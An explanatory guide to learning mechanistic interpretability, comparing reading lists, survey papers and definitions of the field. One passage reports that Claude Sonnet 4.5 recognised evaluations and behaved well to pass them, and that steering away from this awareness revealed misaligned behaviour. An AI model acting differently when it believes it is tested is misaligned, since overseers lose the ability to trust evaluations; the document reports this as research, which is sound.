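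Nanda wants people to start with the skills that give quick feedback. A researcher finds out within hours whether an experiment runs, but may need months to find out whether a research idea was good. Small projects provide a lot of practice at skills like running experiments and don't depend much on skills like judging ideas.

Reading has a smaller role in this plan. Nanda says a common mistake, especially among academics, is to read for months before writing any code. He tells newcomers to skim most papers, often with a language model's help, and to read at least one carefully and in full. They are now meant to browse his 2024 list for a few papers worth exploring, not to read all of it. They read more once they have a question from a project.

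This advice comes from Nanda's experience as a researcher and mentor, and he doesn't compare learners who followed it with learners who read more. He acknowledges that people in the field often repeat existing work, and that someone who has read very little is more likely to do so. But he says early projects are for practice and don't need to be original, and that a proper literature search can wait for the longer projects. That works as long as people start reading more at that point.

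He also distrusts reading alone because lines of research become popular for a year or so, then run into limits and lose support, while the papers remain. Newcomers who catch up through the literature may start on a topic that experienced researchers have left. In 2025 his examples included toy models of algorithmic tasks, which had their own heading in his 2022 list, and small improvements to sparse autoencoders, the largest topic in his 2024 list. He still recommended learning to use the tools, but a beginner who used either list to choose a topic would have been about a year or two behind him.

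### Collections on GitHub

Other lists aim to cover the field more fully and accept suggestions from anyone. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, a survey for newcomers by Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), links to the group's paper collection on GitHub, *awesome-mechanistic-interpretability-lm-papers*. SourcePulse describes the collection as following the survey's categories and beginner's roadmap. It groups papers by technique, evaluation method, finding and application. A newcomer who wants everything on one method will find it more useful than Nanda's selection.

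*Awesome Interpretability in Large Language Models*, by the GitHub user ruizheliUOA, is broader still. Its compiler tries to gather "all relevant resources", including software, tutorials, forums and workshops as well as papers. The papers are in tables by topic, mostly newest first. The tables give each paper's title, venue, date and any code, but no annotations.

Ordering by date is simple and fair, but it doesn't help beginners much. In the October 2024 copy, the first paper under "Interpretable Analysis of LLMs" is about attackers extracting the hidden prompts of language models, and it comes first because it was the newest. At least two papers appear twice, as a preprint and as a conference or workshop version. For advice on where to start, the collection links to Nanda's prerequisites guide and his *Concrete Steps*.

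Open contributions haven't kept these collections up to date either. Anyone can suggest a paper, but someone has to check the suggestions and add them. Rai and colleagues launched their collection in June 2024 and finished a first round of papers in July. In October 2026, SourcePulse listed its last change as about a year old and counted no proposed changes or reported issues in the previous 30 days. The broader collection's compiler described it as active and last changed it on 19 September 2024, according to the October 2024 copy. In November 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes such projects, still listed its last change as about a year old.

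Narrower lists can cover subjects that the general ones neglect. *The Strange Science of Interpretability* announced an open reading list on the philosophy of interpretability and two papers on what counts as a good explanation of a neural network. The list is for philosophers, neuroscientists and social scientists as well as machine learning researchers. According to the announcement, disciplines outside machine learning have studied similar problems for much longer, such as how to describe and intervene on representations in brains. A beginner who wants to run experiments can leave the list for later, but it is a better starting point than Nanda's lists for someone who doubts that the experiments explain anything.

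### One person's taste

About a year and a half after writing the 2024 list, Nanda reviewed it and defended his approach. He thought that surveying every paper is often unhelpful because many are not worth reading, and that his opinions and summaries had made the list more useful. He wished more experienced researchers would write such guides, since they already have the knowledge and newcomers would benefit a great deal. The list had taken him five to ten hours, and he considered even a year of use worth that time, though he admitted that it "direly needs an update".

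The case for opinionated reading lists is strong in a field with so many papers, because beginners can't tell which results have failed to hold up and a neutral list won't show them. The drawback is that Nanda's taste affects what newcomers think the field is, because his lists have become a standard way in.

His own work takes up a growing share of the list. At least four of the 25 or so entries in 2022 were projects he had worked on. In 2024, at least 17 of about 40 came from him, his team at Google DeepMind or researchers he had mentored. A beginner therefore sees much of the field through one group's projects, though his choices may still be sound, since he was supervising a lot of research on the topics he covers.

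The lists also include little work from outside the field's own tradition. In 2022 Nanda wrote that he was "pretty meh" about most academic interpretability research and rarely found it useful. He still included two surveys of it in his lowest group, partly to check whether he was being overconfident. A reader questioned where he drew the line. The 2024 list omits both surveys. It also omits a paper on causal mediation analysis that he had planned to add, even though he now gives that term as another name for activation patching.

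Rai and colleagues report that several researchers criticize work in mechanistic interpretability for often ignoring earlier literature and reinventing existing techniques. One reading list can't have caused this, but a beginner who relied on Nanda's would have trouble noticing it.

He responds to this in the lists themselves. In 2022 he warned that others in the field would disagree with some of his views. In 2024 he presented the list as personal "hot takes" for people with limited time, not as a literature review, and said he was deliberately ignoring the academic norm of citing whoever did something first. He also apologised for recommending so much of his own work and for probably not always making his involvement clear.

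The disclaimer makes clear what kind of list this is, and an experienced reader can adjust for that. Beginners have a harder time because they don't yet know the alternatives, so they need a second source that was compiled differently. In his 2025 guide, Nanda recommends two survey papers, one as a reference for techniques and the other as a quick way to see what researchers are working on. He doesn't think newcomers should prioritize reading the first in full, and he warns that the second's sections were written by opinionated people who often disagree.

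## Survey papers and how they divide the field

A survey paper reviews the research on a topic, sorts it into categories and assesses it. Nanda does some of this in his glossary and reading lists, but readers often have to rely on his experience. Survey authors normally explain how they divide the subject and cite studies to support their claims.

Nanda's glossary describes a modest version of the universality hypothesis and a bolder one that he thinks is probably false. Bereska and Gavves also define two versions in their 2024 review. Under the weak version, models tend to reach similar solutions, but the exact features and circuits can vary with architecture, training settings or random starting weights. Under the strong version, the same core features and circuits appear in every model with similar tasks, data and training. Bereska and Gavves cite several experiments and conclude that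 the evidence supports only the weak version. Rai and colleagues report a measurement on GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds, in which only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons were universal. This is evidence against strong universality for neurons, but the models could still share features stored in different directions.

Some authors search the literature systematically. They choose databases and search terms in advance and publish their rules for including a paper, so that others can repeat the search. Some surveys are also peer reviewed, meaning that other researchers check them before a journal or conference publishes them. Authors often post a preprint first, and it can look like a reviewed article, so readers may want to check whether their version has been reviewed.

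### The surveys of 2022 to 2024

*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker et al., 2022) is the earliest of the main surveys. It covers inner interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. Bereska and Gavves treat mechanistic interpretability as one approach to inner interpretability, and refer readers to Räuker and colleagues for a detailed account of the methods. The 2022 survey predates the 2023 work that brought sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to language models, so newcomers now need it mainly for older techniques.

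Bereska and Gavves, both at the University of Amsterdam, wrote for AI researchers and practitioners. They begin by comparing mechanistic interpretability with other ways of explaining models, then cover its concepts, methods, current research, relevance to safety and unsolved problems. They put their main definitions and hypotheses in numbered boxes, so their section on concepts can also serve as a short glossary. Their table of methods sorts each one by four properties:

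- whether researchers only observe the model or also change something in it
- whether they use the method on a finished model or build it in before or during training
- whether it applies to one component or the whole model
- whether it gives a partial or a comprehensive explanation

Bereska and Gavves warn that these are only general tendencies. For instance, an SAE breaks down activations locally, but its users may hope to separate the features of the whole model.

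They also explain why the direction of activation patching matters. Suppose a behaviour depends on two components, A and B. A researcher can break A during a normal run, or restore A during a run on a corrupted input that disables both components.

| Experiment | The behaviour needs both A and B | Either A or B is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Break A in a normal run | The behaviour stops, so the researcher finds A | The behaviour continues, so the researcher misses A |
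| Restore A in a corrupted run | The behaviour is still missing, so the researcher misses A | The behaviour returns, so the researcher finds A |

Breaking A tests whether it is necessary, and restoring it tests whether it is sufficient. Rai and colleagues explain this correctly. Bereska and Gavves do too in their main text, but the caption of their diagram swaps the two experiments, so a learner who studies only the diagram will get the method backwards.

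Ferrando and colleagues published a technical primer on transformer language models in the same year. According to Rai and colleagues, it covers the field technique by technique, has little on applications and discusses future research only briefly. It therefore suits readers who are comfortable with mathematics and want to know how the models and methods work.

Rai and colleagues wrote their survey for people starting out in research, such as new doctoral students. The main text is about 35 pages long. They first describe the techniques, then organize the field by the question a researcher wants to answer.

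### A route for beginners

Rai and colleagues' "Beginner's Roadmap" divides research into studies of features, circuits and universality. For each kind, it sets out the steps and the techniques that suit them, then shows how published studies followed those steps.

A feature study can be targeted or open-ended. In a targeted study, the researcher starts with a guess, such as "this layer detects French text", and tests it. Rai and colleagues' example is a study by Gurnee and colleagues, who looked for 100 features in seven language models. To test for French, they collected French and other text, recorded the layer's activations on each, and trained a probe to tell the two apart. They then retrained the probe several times on fewer and fewer neurons, each time keeping those with the largest coefficients, and tested it on new examples. If nearly everything the probe flags is French but it misses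 a lot of French text, the chosen neurons may detect something narrower, such as French nouns.

The other option is Patchscopes, in which the researcher copies an activation into a new prompt that gets the model to describe it. This requires no training, but writing a prompt that draws out an abstract feature can be hard.

In an open-ended study, the researcher tries to list every feature in an activation without choosing them in advance. The first step is to observe the activation, for example with the logit lens, which turns an intermediate activation into scores for possible next tokens. For the prompt "English translation for nourriture is", the logit lens may show that the model is about to output "food", but it probably won't show that the model has also detected French text, since that isn't a candidate for the next word. The researcher can also look at the text that activates a neuron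 most strongly, though a polysemantic neuron will give a confusing mixture. Rai and colleagues suggest training an SAE and examining the text that activates its latents instead.

Next, a person or a language model writes a label for each neuron or latent. In one study, the labellers called a neuron interpretable only if a single rule explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations. Researchers then check how easy the description is to understand and whether the feature exists in the model. They usually check the second indirectly, for example by measuring how accurately the SAE reconstructs the activations. A more direct test is to change the feature's value and see what happens to the output.

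A circuit study has five steps. Rai and colleagues illustrate them with Wang and colleagues' work on how GPT-2 Small completes the sentence about John and Mary:

1. **Choose a behaviour and a dataset.** The model should perform the behaviour reliably, because otherwise there may be no clear mechanism to find. Wang and colleagues generated many sentences of this form.
2. **Decide what counts as a component.** They used attention heads, and counted the same head at different token positions as separate components. They left out the MLP layers.
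3. **Find the important components.** They patched the path from each head to the output and measured the change in the difference between the two names' scores. This led them to the circuit's 26 heads.
4. **Work out what each component does.** One head in layer 9 attended strongly to the correct name, so they guessed that it copied the name to the output. The more attention it paid to the name, the more it raised that name's score, with a correlation above 0.81. They also checked how often the input name was among the five tokens that the head's output favoured most. For heads of this type it was over 95 per cent of the time, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head.
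5. **Evaluate the circuit.** A faithful circuit performs nearly as well alone as the full model does. A minimal one has no unnecessary components. To test whether it is complete, researchers remove the same components from the circuit and from the full model, and check that both still behave alike.

In a universality study, researchers choose whether to compare features or circuits, and what to vary between the models, such as size, training data or random seed. They then run the same analysis on each model and compare the results. They can also compare different tasks within one model. Rai and colleagues point out that universality is usually a matter of degree.

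This is the most practical guidance in any of the surveys, because beginners can see why they would use each technique and what to do with the result. But the steps make some choices look more routine than they are. Wang and colleagues left out MLP layers in the second step, so the circuit they found could not include any. A circuit found by following these steps may therefore be incomplete.

### Open problems and literature searches

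*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) focuses on what researchers still can't do. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, combined the views of 29 authors, including Nanda, on behalf of the funder Schmidt Sciences. The 36-page main text has three parts, on methods, applications, and social and policy questions. It is most useful to people who know the basics and want to choose a research problem.

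"Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" divides methods into two approaches. In reverse engineering, researchers break a network into components, describe what each does and test the descriptions. If a test fails, they revise the components or the descriptions. In concept-based interpretability, researchers start with a human concept and look for the components that represent it.

Sharkey and colleagues then go through the weaknesses of each method. They list eight for SAEs and related methods, including the cost of training them, the lack of any guarantee that a useful concept will have its own latent, and large reconstruction errors. In one experiment, researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an SAE that had 16 million latents. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. The list could discourage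 a beginner, but it is worth reading for anyone who has learned about SAEs from a shorter guide.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka wrote *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) hoping to attract new researchers. They approach the subject from explainable AI, the broader study of how to explain AI systems' decisions. They sort methods by how much of the network researchers study, what task they are trying to do, and whether they observe the network or intervene in it.

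Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched three databases and acknowledged the difficulties. A search for "mechanistic interpretability" in Web of Science on 17 April 2025 found only 24 papers. Much of the early work is on blogs and forums, which the databases don't cover, and some researchers do relevant work without using the name. Many results from PubMed, a medical database, were irrelevant papers about biological mechanisms, including a study of a type of brain tumour. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka presented detailed results only from Scopus. Their counts are reasonable evidence that use of the term is growing, but can't show how large the field is. An informal list that includes blog posts may cover early work better than a formal search.

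Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give pseudo-code for probes, the logit lens and activation patching, which should help readers who find code easier to follow than equations. But their logit lens multiplies the activation directly by the matrix that produces token scores, without first applying layer normalisation as Rai and colleagues do. Layer normalisation subtracts the vector's average from each number, rescales the result and applies a learned adjustment to each coordinate. The model normally does this before its final multiplication, and skipping it can change which tokens score highest.

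*Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) covers research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values and intentions. Naseem organises the survey around the progress researchers have made, the challenges that remain and the most promising directions. Most techniques get no more than a short paragraph, so it works as a quick overview for someone who already works on alignment. Its discussion of how models represent different cultures and moral views is unusually long. Its vocabulary may confuse readers, because Naseem uses "polysemantic" for features that are spread over several neurons, although the term normally describes the neurons themselves.

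*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) is a scoping review, which maps the research on a subject without necessarily judging the quality of each study. It covers transformer circuits, then superposition and SAEs, then methods of controlling models, and finally neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules. That last topic makes the review most useful to readers who come from logic or symbolic AI.

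This survey follows published guidelines for scoping reviews. It draws on searches of Google Scholar and a preprint server for work from 2018 to 2026, with priority given to the last two years. Titles and abstracts were screened before full papers were read. For each included paper, the survey records the type of model, the technique, the size of the models tested and whether the code was available. This procedure is more formal than in most of the other surveys. But the methods section doesn't give the exact search terms or the number of papers found and kept, so nobody else can repeat the search exactly. The survey also excludes non-technical position papers, where a reader might expect to find some of the criticism of the field.

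Some claims in these surveys are too strong. Sawant and Krejčí write that without universality, efforts to understand large language models would be "practically doomed to failure". Bereska and Gavves's weak version of universality allows models to share general principles while differing in detail. Even if a circuit exists in only one model, understanding it could be useful to the people who run that model.

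### The largest survey

The longest of these surveys, by Barez and colleagues, has 27 authors and a main text of 128 pages. They want to help researchers choose and combine methods, and they ask whether understanding a model makes it safer. The survey covers concepts first, then technical methods, research directions, and finally safety and open problems.

Barez and colleagues group methods by shared ideas and introduce each one through the problem it was meant to solve. They also discuss what each method assumes about the model and how strong a conclusion it can support. For example, showing that an intervention changes a behaviour establishes much less than identifying the exact mechanism behind it. The chapters on features, circuits and training each include a case study of induction heads, so a learner can compare three kinds of analysis using the same example.

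The survey comes with notebooks of explanations and runnable code, including worked examples that reproduce key findings from the methods it covers. Learners can change a prompt or a component, predict what will happen and check the prediction at once. This fits Nanda's advice to start small projects early. But running finished code is much easier than writing it, and a notebook that works on one example doesn't show that the finding applies to other models. Notebook users will still benefit from an exercise like building GPT-2 from a template.

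Barez and colleagues colour their citations to separate formally published work from the rest, including in their diagram of the field, which gives a few representative papers for each type of method. A learner can use the colours to see which methods rest mainly on work without formal peer review, and look for independent tests before depending on them. The colours can go out of date when a preprint is later published. Nanda's notes on papers that correct other papers are more useful for learning about flaws that researchers have since found in published results.

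### Three techniques in four classifications

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model handles French text. They could train a probe to tell French from other languages using the model's activations. They could train an SAE and look for a latent that is active on French. They could also use activation patching, copying an activation from a French sentence into a run on an English one to see whether the output changes. All three techniques could be part of the same project, but a newcomer will find them under different headings in different surveys:

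| Technique | Bereska and Gavves | Rai and colleagues | Sharkey and colleagues | Naseem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Observation | Targeted feature study | Concept-based interpretability | Observational analysis |
| Activation patching | Intervention | Circuit study, finding components | Reverse engineering, describing components | Circuit discovery |
| Sparse autoencoder | Observation | Open-ended feature study | Reverse engineering, breaking down the network | Feature discovery |

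Bereska and Gavves group probes with SAEs because neither changes how the model runs. Sharkey and colleagues separate them because a researcher needs a concept in mind to train a probe, but can train an SAE first and look for concepts afterwards. Rai and colleagues make much the same distinction, but treat both as ways of studying features.

Sharkey and colleagues treat SAEs and activation patching as steps in the same process, since a researcher can use an SAE to break a network into parts and patching to find out what the parts do. Bereska and Gavves put the two techniques in opposite categories but recommend combining them in a similar way.

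Naseem names some headings after what the researcher does, such as "observational analysis", and others after what the researcher is looking for, such as "circuit discovery". Activation patching fits under "circuit discovery", but it would also fit under "causal intervention", the heading that contains steering. A newcomer could wrongly conclude that patching isn't a causal intervention.

Probes are the hardest of the three to place, partly because researchers disagree about what makes a method mechanistic. Rai and colleagues put them under "Others" in their chapter on techniques, although probes are one of the main tools in the roadmap. Barez and colleagues discuss them in two separate chapters, and Sawant and Krejčí introduce them as a forerunner of the field.

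Newcomers will usually find a technique faster by searching for its name than by guessing which heading a survey lists it under, but the headings are more useful for deciding what to do with it. Bereska and Gavves's classification quickly shows whether a technique can provide causal evidence. Rai and colleagues' is better for choosing a technique to answer a particular question, and Sharkey and colleagues' shows what work remains after using it. For example, someone who has found a French latent with an SAE still has to describe what it does and test that description.

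### Choosing a survey today

A newcomer who plans to do research should start with the roadmap by Rai and colleagues, then use the survey by Barez and colleagues as a reference. The roadmap is short enough to read in full, and its basic steps are still sound. Its section on SAEs covers several improved designs but not transcoders or crosscoders, and the roadmap predates attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025. The survey fills most of these gaps, but few people will want to read it from beginning to end, and it will need updating for work after mid-2026.

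Readers who want a shorter introduction to the field's concepts and its connection with safety can still use Bereska and Gavves's survey. It covers transcoders but predates crosscoders and attribution graphs. It also has a section on causal abstraction, a formal way of testing whether a simple explanation matches a network's computation. Barez and colleagues chose not to cover that subject in depth in their newer survey. Ferrando and colleagues' primer is about as old as Bereska and Gavves's survey and also lacks the newer circuit methods.

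"Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" (Sharkey et al., January 2025) is the best survey for someone looking for an unsolved problem. It covers crosscoders but not attribution graphs, and researchers may have made progress on some of its problems since it was published. Anyone who picks a topic from it should search for later work first.

A survey can be less current than its publication date suggests. Naseem's survey is from 2026, but its methods section cites nothing later than 2024, and its table of techniques has no entry for transcoders or crosscoders. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka published theirs in late 2025, but the last of its eleven milestones is from 2023. Both can still help readers from neighbouring areas, who may recognise the questions even if the methods are new to them. Readers can check how current a survey is on a topic by looking at the dates of the studies it cites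 on that topic.

Some of these surveys share authors, so a second survey may not be an independent opinion. Stella Biderman and Mor Geva co-wrote both Sharkey and colleagues' survey and Barez and colleagues', and Ziyu Yao co-wrote both Rai and colleagues' and Barez and colleagues'. Beginners who want a view from outside these groups could read Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, but they would need to learn about the newer methods elsewhere.

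## What counts as "mechanistic interpretability"

Some work other than probes is also hard to classify. According to a footnote in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field still has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Most of the guides define "mechanistic interpretability" anyway, and a study may count under one definition but not another.

### What each definition requires

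In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda defines the field as reverse engineering networks "from the learned weights down to human-interpretable algorithms". This seems to describe the field's goal rather than a test that every study must pass, because taken literally it would exclude one of his main examples, which he still treats as mechanistic. In that study, Wang and colleagues found the "John and Mary" circuit in GPT-2 Small mainly by patching activations, not by working through the weights. Nanda says their method reliably shows that some signal stops certain heads from attending to the repeated name, but not what the signal is.

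Bereska and Gavves set a higher goal, to specify a network's computation completely, possibly in as much detail as pseudocode. They say the field stands out mainly for this ambition and its strong motivation towards AI safety. Both are hard to use as tests of whether a single study is mechanistic. Wang and colleagues explained one behaviour of one small model, which is far from a complete account of its computation. And if two researchers run the same experiment, one to make AI safer and the other out of curiosity, it would be odd to call only one of the results mechanistic. Ambition and motive better describe what many people in the field hoped for in 2024.

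Bereska and Gavves also contrast the field with three other approaches. Behavioural methods compare inputs with outputs, attributional methods estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the output, and concept-based methods search a model's activations for human concepts such as honesty. They put probes and steering in the concept-based group, although their chapter on mechanistic methods also covers probes.

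Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define the field as "studying the inner computations of neural networks and translating them into human-understandable algorithms". Their definition keeps the goal of recovering algorithms but omits the learned weights, the aim of completeness and the safety motive. They acknowledge that most current research completes only part of this translation, such as finding the components responsible for a feature. Their classification also includes methods that only observe a model.

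Barez and colleagues instead require an analysis to examine a model's internals, such as its activations, components or learned parameters, and to use interventions to support causal claims. A study can meet both criteria without producing an algorithm.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published in December 2025, gives a broader definition. It defines mechanistic interpretability as work that uses a model's weights or activations ("mechanistic") and tries to understand or explain the model's behaviour ("interpretability"), with or without an intervention. The team chose this wording because many people in the field do something other than reverse engineering. For example, the team considers sparse autoencoders (SAEs) too inaccurate to count as reverse engineering, and SAEs describe representations rather than mechanisms.

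Other recent definitions are much stricter. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) limits the field to explanations that are "Model-level, Ontic, Causal-Mechanistic, and Falsifiable". In philosophy of science, an ontic explanation refers to things that really exist, not just to ideas that help someone understand. A causal-mechanistic explanation covers a process from beginning to end. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires a mechanistic explanation to describe the variables inside a model and how they cause its behaviour. The description must also refer to particular places in the model, consist of parts that combine, make correct predictions about new examples, and be testable by intervention. A researcher who had explained how a model detects French, for example, would have to predict correctly how it responds to sentences nobody has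 tried yet. None of the guides' definitions mentions prediction on new examples.

### Four meanings in use

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, examined how researchers use the term as well as how they define it. They describe four meanings:

| Meaning | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that explains a network through its causal mechanisms |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals |
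| Narrow cultural | Any research from the mechanistic interpretability community |
| Broad cultural | Any research on AI interpretability, especially on language models |

In the narrow technical sense of "mechanistic interpretability", a causal mechanism is a function that turns some of a model's variables (the causes) into others (the effects). To do work that qualifies, researchers have to explain at least part of the path from input to output, using causal methods and examining the representations in between. Testing a model's answers to different prompts doesn't qualify, because it doesn't involve examining those representations. Finding that an activation rises whenever the text is French doesn't qualify either, because it shows only a correlation.

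Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of a model that reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". An account of the induction heads involved is mechanistic in this sense. But some researchers want an even narrower definition that requires the complete causal path, including how the model recognises a repeating two-token pattern and how it gets from attending to the earlier tokens to predicting "B". Few people have adopted this definition, which would exclude most of the field's early work.

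The broad technical sense grew out of the narrow one. The organisers of a 2024 workshop on the subject defined it as reverse engineering, "often by examining the weights and activations", but didn't say which methods were acceptable. Since researchers have to look inside a network before they can reverse engineer it, many came to count looking inside as enough to qualify. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), a study of a video model, uses both senses in one paragraph. It starts from Bereska and Gavves's definition, which calls for causal analysis, then describes observation as one of the field's two main branches, with probes and the logit lens as examples.

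In the narrow cultural sense, a paper's label depends more on its authors than on its methods, so two papers could use the same method on the same model and get different labels. Saphra and Wiegreffe assign a paper to the mechanistic interpretability community if its lead authors entered the field through that community or through the AI alignment community. They assign it to the older community if its lead authors have close ties to interpretability research at the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main academic society for natural language processing (NLP).

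### How two communities formed

Saphra and Wiegreffe explain the cultural meanings through the field's history. NLP researchers were publishing analyses of linguistic structure in neural networks by 2016. Their BlackboxNLP workshop, first held in 2018, became one of the most popular at ACL conferences, and ACL added an interpretability track to its main conference in 2020. These researchers trained probes, studied attention patterns and linked behaviours to individual neurons, and many checked their findings about neurons by intervening.

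Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, when machine learning research was mostly about images. Saphra found that at one major conference that year, over three times as many papers cited the leading computer vision conference as cited any Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conference. Interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classification, and researchers were becoming sceptical of them. Olah has confirmed that he wanted to distinguish the study of circuits, which was new in computer vision, from saliency methods.

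This line of research moved to language models in 2021. Saphra and Wiegreffe say its goals and methods there continued work that NLP researchers were already doing, and they argue that the main difference was cultural. Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP or outside machine learning altogether, often because they believed that language models could threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their research on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they thought it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities. Many NLP researchers didn't know this community existed, and its members may have assumed that NLP researchers were absent from the forums because they weren't interested.

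The boundary between the two was hard to state in technical terms. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote Nanda's glossary, where he says mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" and mentions its culture and "research taste". He classified activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to the ROME paper, but classified ROME itself, which uses patching to edit a model, as non-mechanistic. Two other teams had already applied patching to neural networks in 2020. Researchers in the newer community later took up gradient-based attribution, the family of methods that includes saliency maps, so Olah's original contrast no longer separated the two either.

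An exchange under Nanda's 2022 reading list shows the same difficulty. Nanda had described *Toward Transparent AI*, the survey by Räuker and colleagues, as covering the rest of interpretability. A reader pointed out that the survey was about learned features and internal structure, which sounded like mechanistic interpretability, and asked what the distinction was. Nanda agreed that this was a fair point and didn't offer a technical distinction. He said that he had only skimmed the survey, that much of it hadn't seemed interesting to him, and that he might change his mind after reading it properly. His reply was informal and doesn't prove much about the field, but he had classified the survey by how interesting it seemed to him.

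When members of the newer community began publishing at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media that the community was ignoring or reinventing earlier work. Many NLP researchers then started using the label themselves, which produced its broad cultural meaning. They did so partly to show that they were engaging with the newer community. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that they also did so because students and funders were interested in "mechanistic interpretability".

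Saphra and Wiegreffe's account of how Olah chose the name is well supported, because he has confirmed it. Their account of the dispute rests largely on social media posts, and both had published in the older field before the newer community turned to language. They also don't measure how often researchers use each meaning. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka retell much of the same history but disagree about the outcome, saying academia has not broadly adopted the word "mechanistic". They also describe AI safety as the shared goal of both communities, whereas Saphra and Wiegreffe list the shared motives as social responsibility, curiosity and better tools, and describe catastrophic risk as mainly a concern of the newer group.

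### Four cases that test the definitions

Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe to detect French in a model's activations, finds that it works on new sentences, and stops there. Barez and colleagues wouldn't call this mechanistic until someone used the probe's direction to intervene on the model. Google DeepMind's team would call it mechanistic as long as the purpose was to understand the model. The team also recommends probes for detecting misuse, but its definition would exclude a probe used only for that.

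Saphra and Wiegreffe report that in poorly designed experiments, many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. A high probing score in such an experiment is therefore weak evidence of what the model learned.

The second case is a steering vector that works, although nobody can fully explain why. In Anthropic's usual pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0 per cent. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a direction associated with this awareness. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

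This meets both of Barez and colleagues' criteria, since the researchers changed the model's internals and measured the effect. Barez and colleagues also list steering as an example of an intervention. Google DeepMind says it is not mechanistic interpretability, because the main purpose was to control the model and the researchers' understanding of the model remained highly incomplete. Bereska and Gavves would call it concept-based.

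The experiment supports the claim that subtracting the vector changed the model's behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that awareness of being tested had been hiding misalignment. Google DeepMind points out that the vector might also contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour. The team doesn't think this happened, but says researchers need to check for it.

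Barez and colleagues therefore disagree with Google DeepMind about both the probe and the steering vector, and neither definition is simply stricter than the other. The survey defines the field by the kind of evidence, while the DeepMind team defines it by the purpose of the work.

The third case is training-data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to examples in its training data. Some methods search the training text for passages that match the output. Others use gradients to estimate how giving a particular example more weight in training would have changed the model. Barez and colleagues say this research fails both of their criteria because it attributes the behaviour to the data and ignores the computation in between. They cover it anyway because researchers increasingly use mechanistic analysis to form a hypothesis about where a behaviour came from, then check it against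 the training data.

Their verdict is clearly right for text search, but less clearly right for the gradient-based methods. Those methods calculate how a model's learned parameters respond to training examples, and the first criterion counts learned parameters as internals. They also estimate a causal effect, although the cause is a training example and not an internal component. The criteria would exclude these methods more clearly by requiring causal claims about what happens inside the model as it processes an input. A gradient-based method could count under Google DeepMind's wording, because it uses the weights to explain behaviour.

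The last case is the research programme that Nanda's team proposed in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had been trying to reverse engineer networks as completely as possible but was disappointed with the progress. It now starts from a safety problem, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. These include steering and probing, but also changing the prompt and reading the model's written reasoning, neither of which requires access to its internals.

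The Google DeepMind team says its new programme is not really mechanistic interpretability. It describes the scope as "mechanistic OR interpretability", which covers any work that uses a model's internals or tries to understand its behaviour. This excludes only ordinary machine learning, which does neither. The team also accepts that, strictly speaking, it is giving up on complete reverse engineering. The programme therefore lacks the ambition that Bereska and Gavves consider distinctive of the field, but it has the safety motive.

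In the narrow cultural sense, however, the whole programme counts, because a well-known mechanistic interpretability team is doing it. The team justifies the change by arguing that the field's "skills, tools and tastes" are useful for other problems. This resembles how Nanda described the field in 2022.

The table compares the definitions. Some answers follow from a definition's wording, because its authors don't discuss every case.

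| Definition | Probe, no intervention | Unexplained steering vector | Training-data attribution | Pragmatic programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda, 2022 | No | No | No | Only reverse engineering |
| Bereska and Gavves | No, but covered as a method | No | No | No, not aiming for completeness |
| Kowalska and Kwaśnicka | No by the definition, yes by their classification | No, without an algorithm | No | Only work that yields algorithms |
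| Barez and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Only interventions on internals |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, if the aim is understanding | No | Possibly, if gradient-based | Only work that uses internals to understand |
| Narrow technical | No | Doubtful, since it shows an effect but no mechanism | No | Only causal explanations |
| Broad technical | Yes | Probably | Mostly no | Only work on internals |
| Narrow cultural | Depends on the authors | Depends on the authors | Depends on the authors | Yes |
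| Broad cultural | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearly all |

### Strict and loose definitions

The main argument for a strict definition is that it limits what researchers can claim. Barez and colleagues observe that studies with the same label can support very different conclusions. The Sonnet result and Wang and colleagues' study both involve interventions, but only Wang and colleagues identify components and explain how they work together. If "mechanistic" meant that researchers had found and tested a mechanism, readers would know to expect that kind of evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* likens the difference to that between fitting a statistical model to data and identifying what causes the pattern.

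*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defines the field strictly, but adds in a footnote that excluding other interpretability work doesn't imply that it is worthless. Purely descriptive methods help causal research because they often suggest where to intervene.

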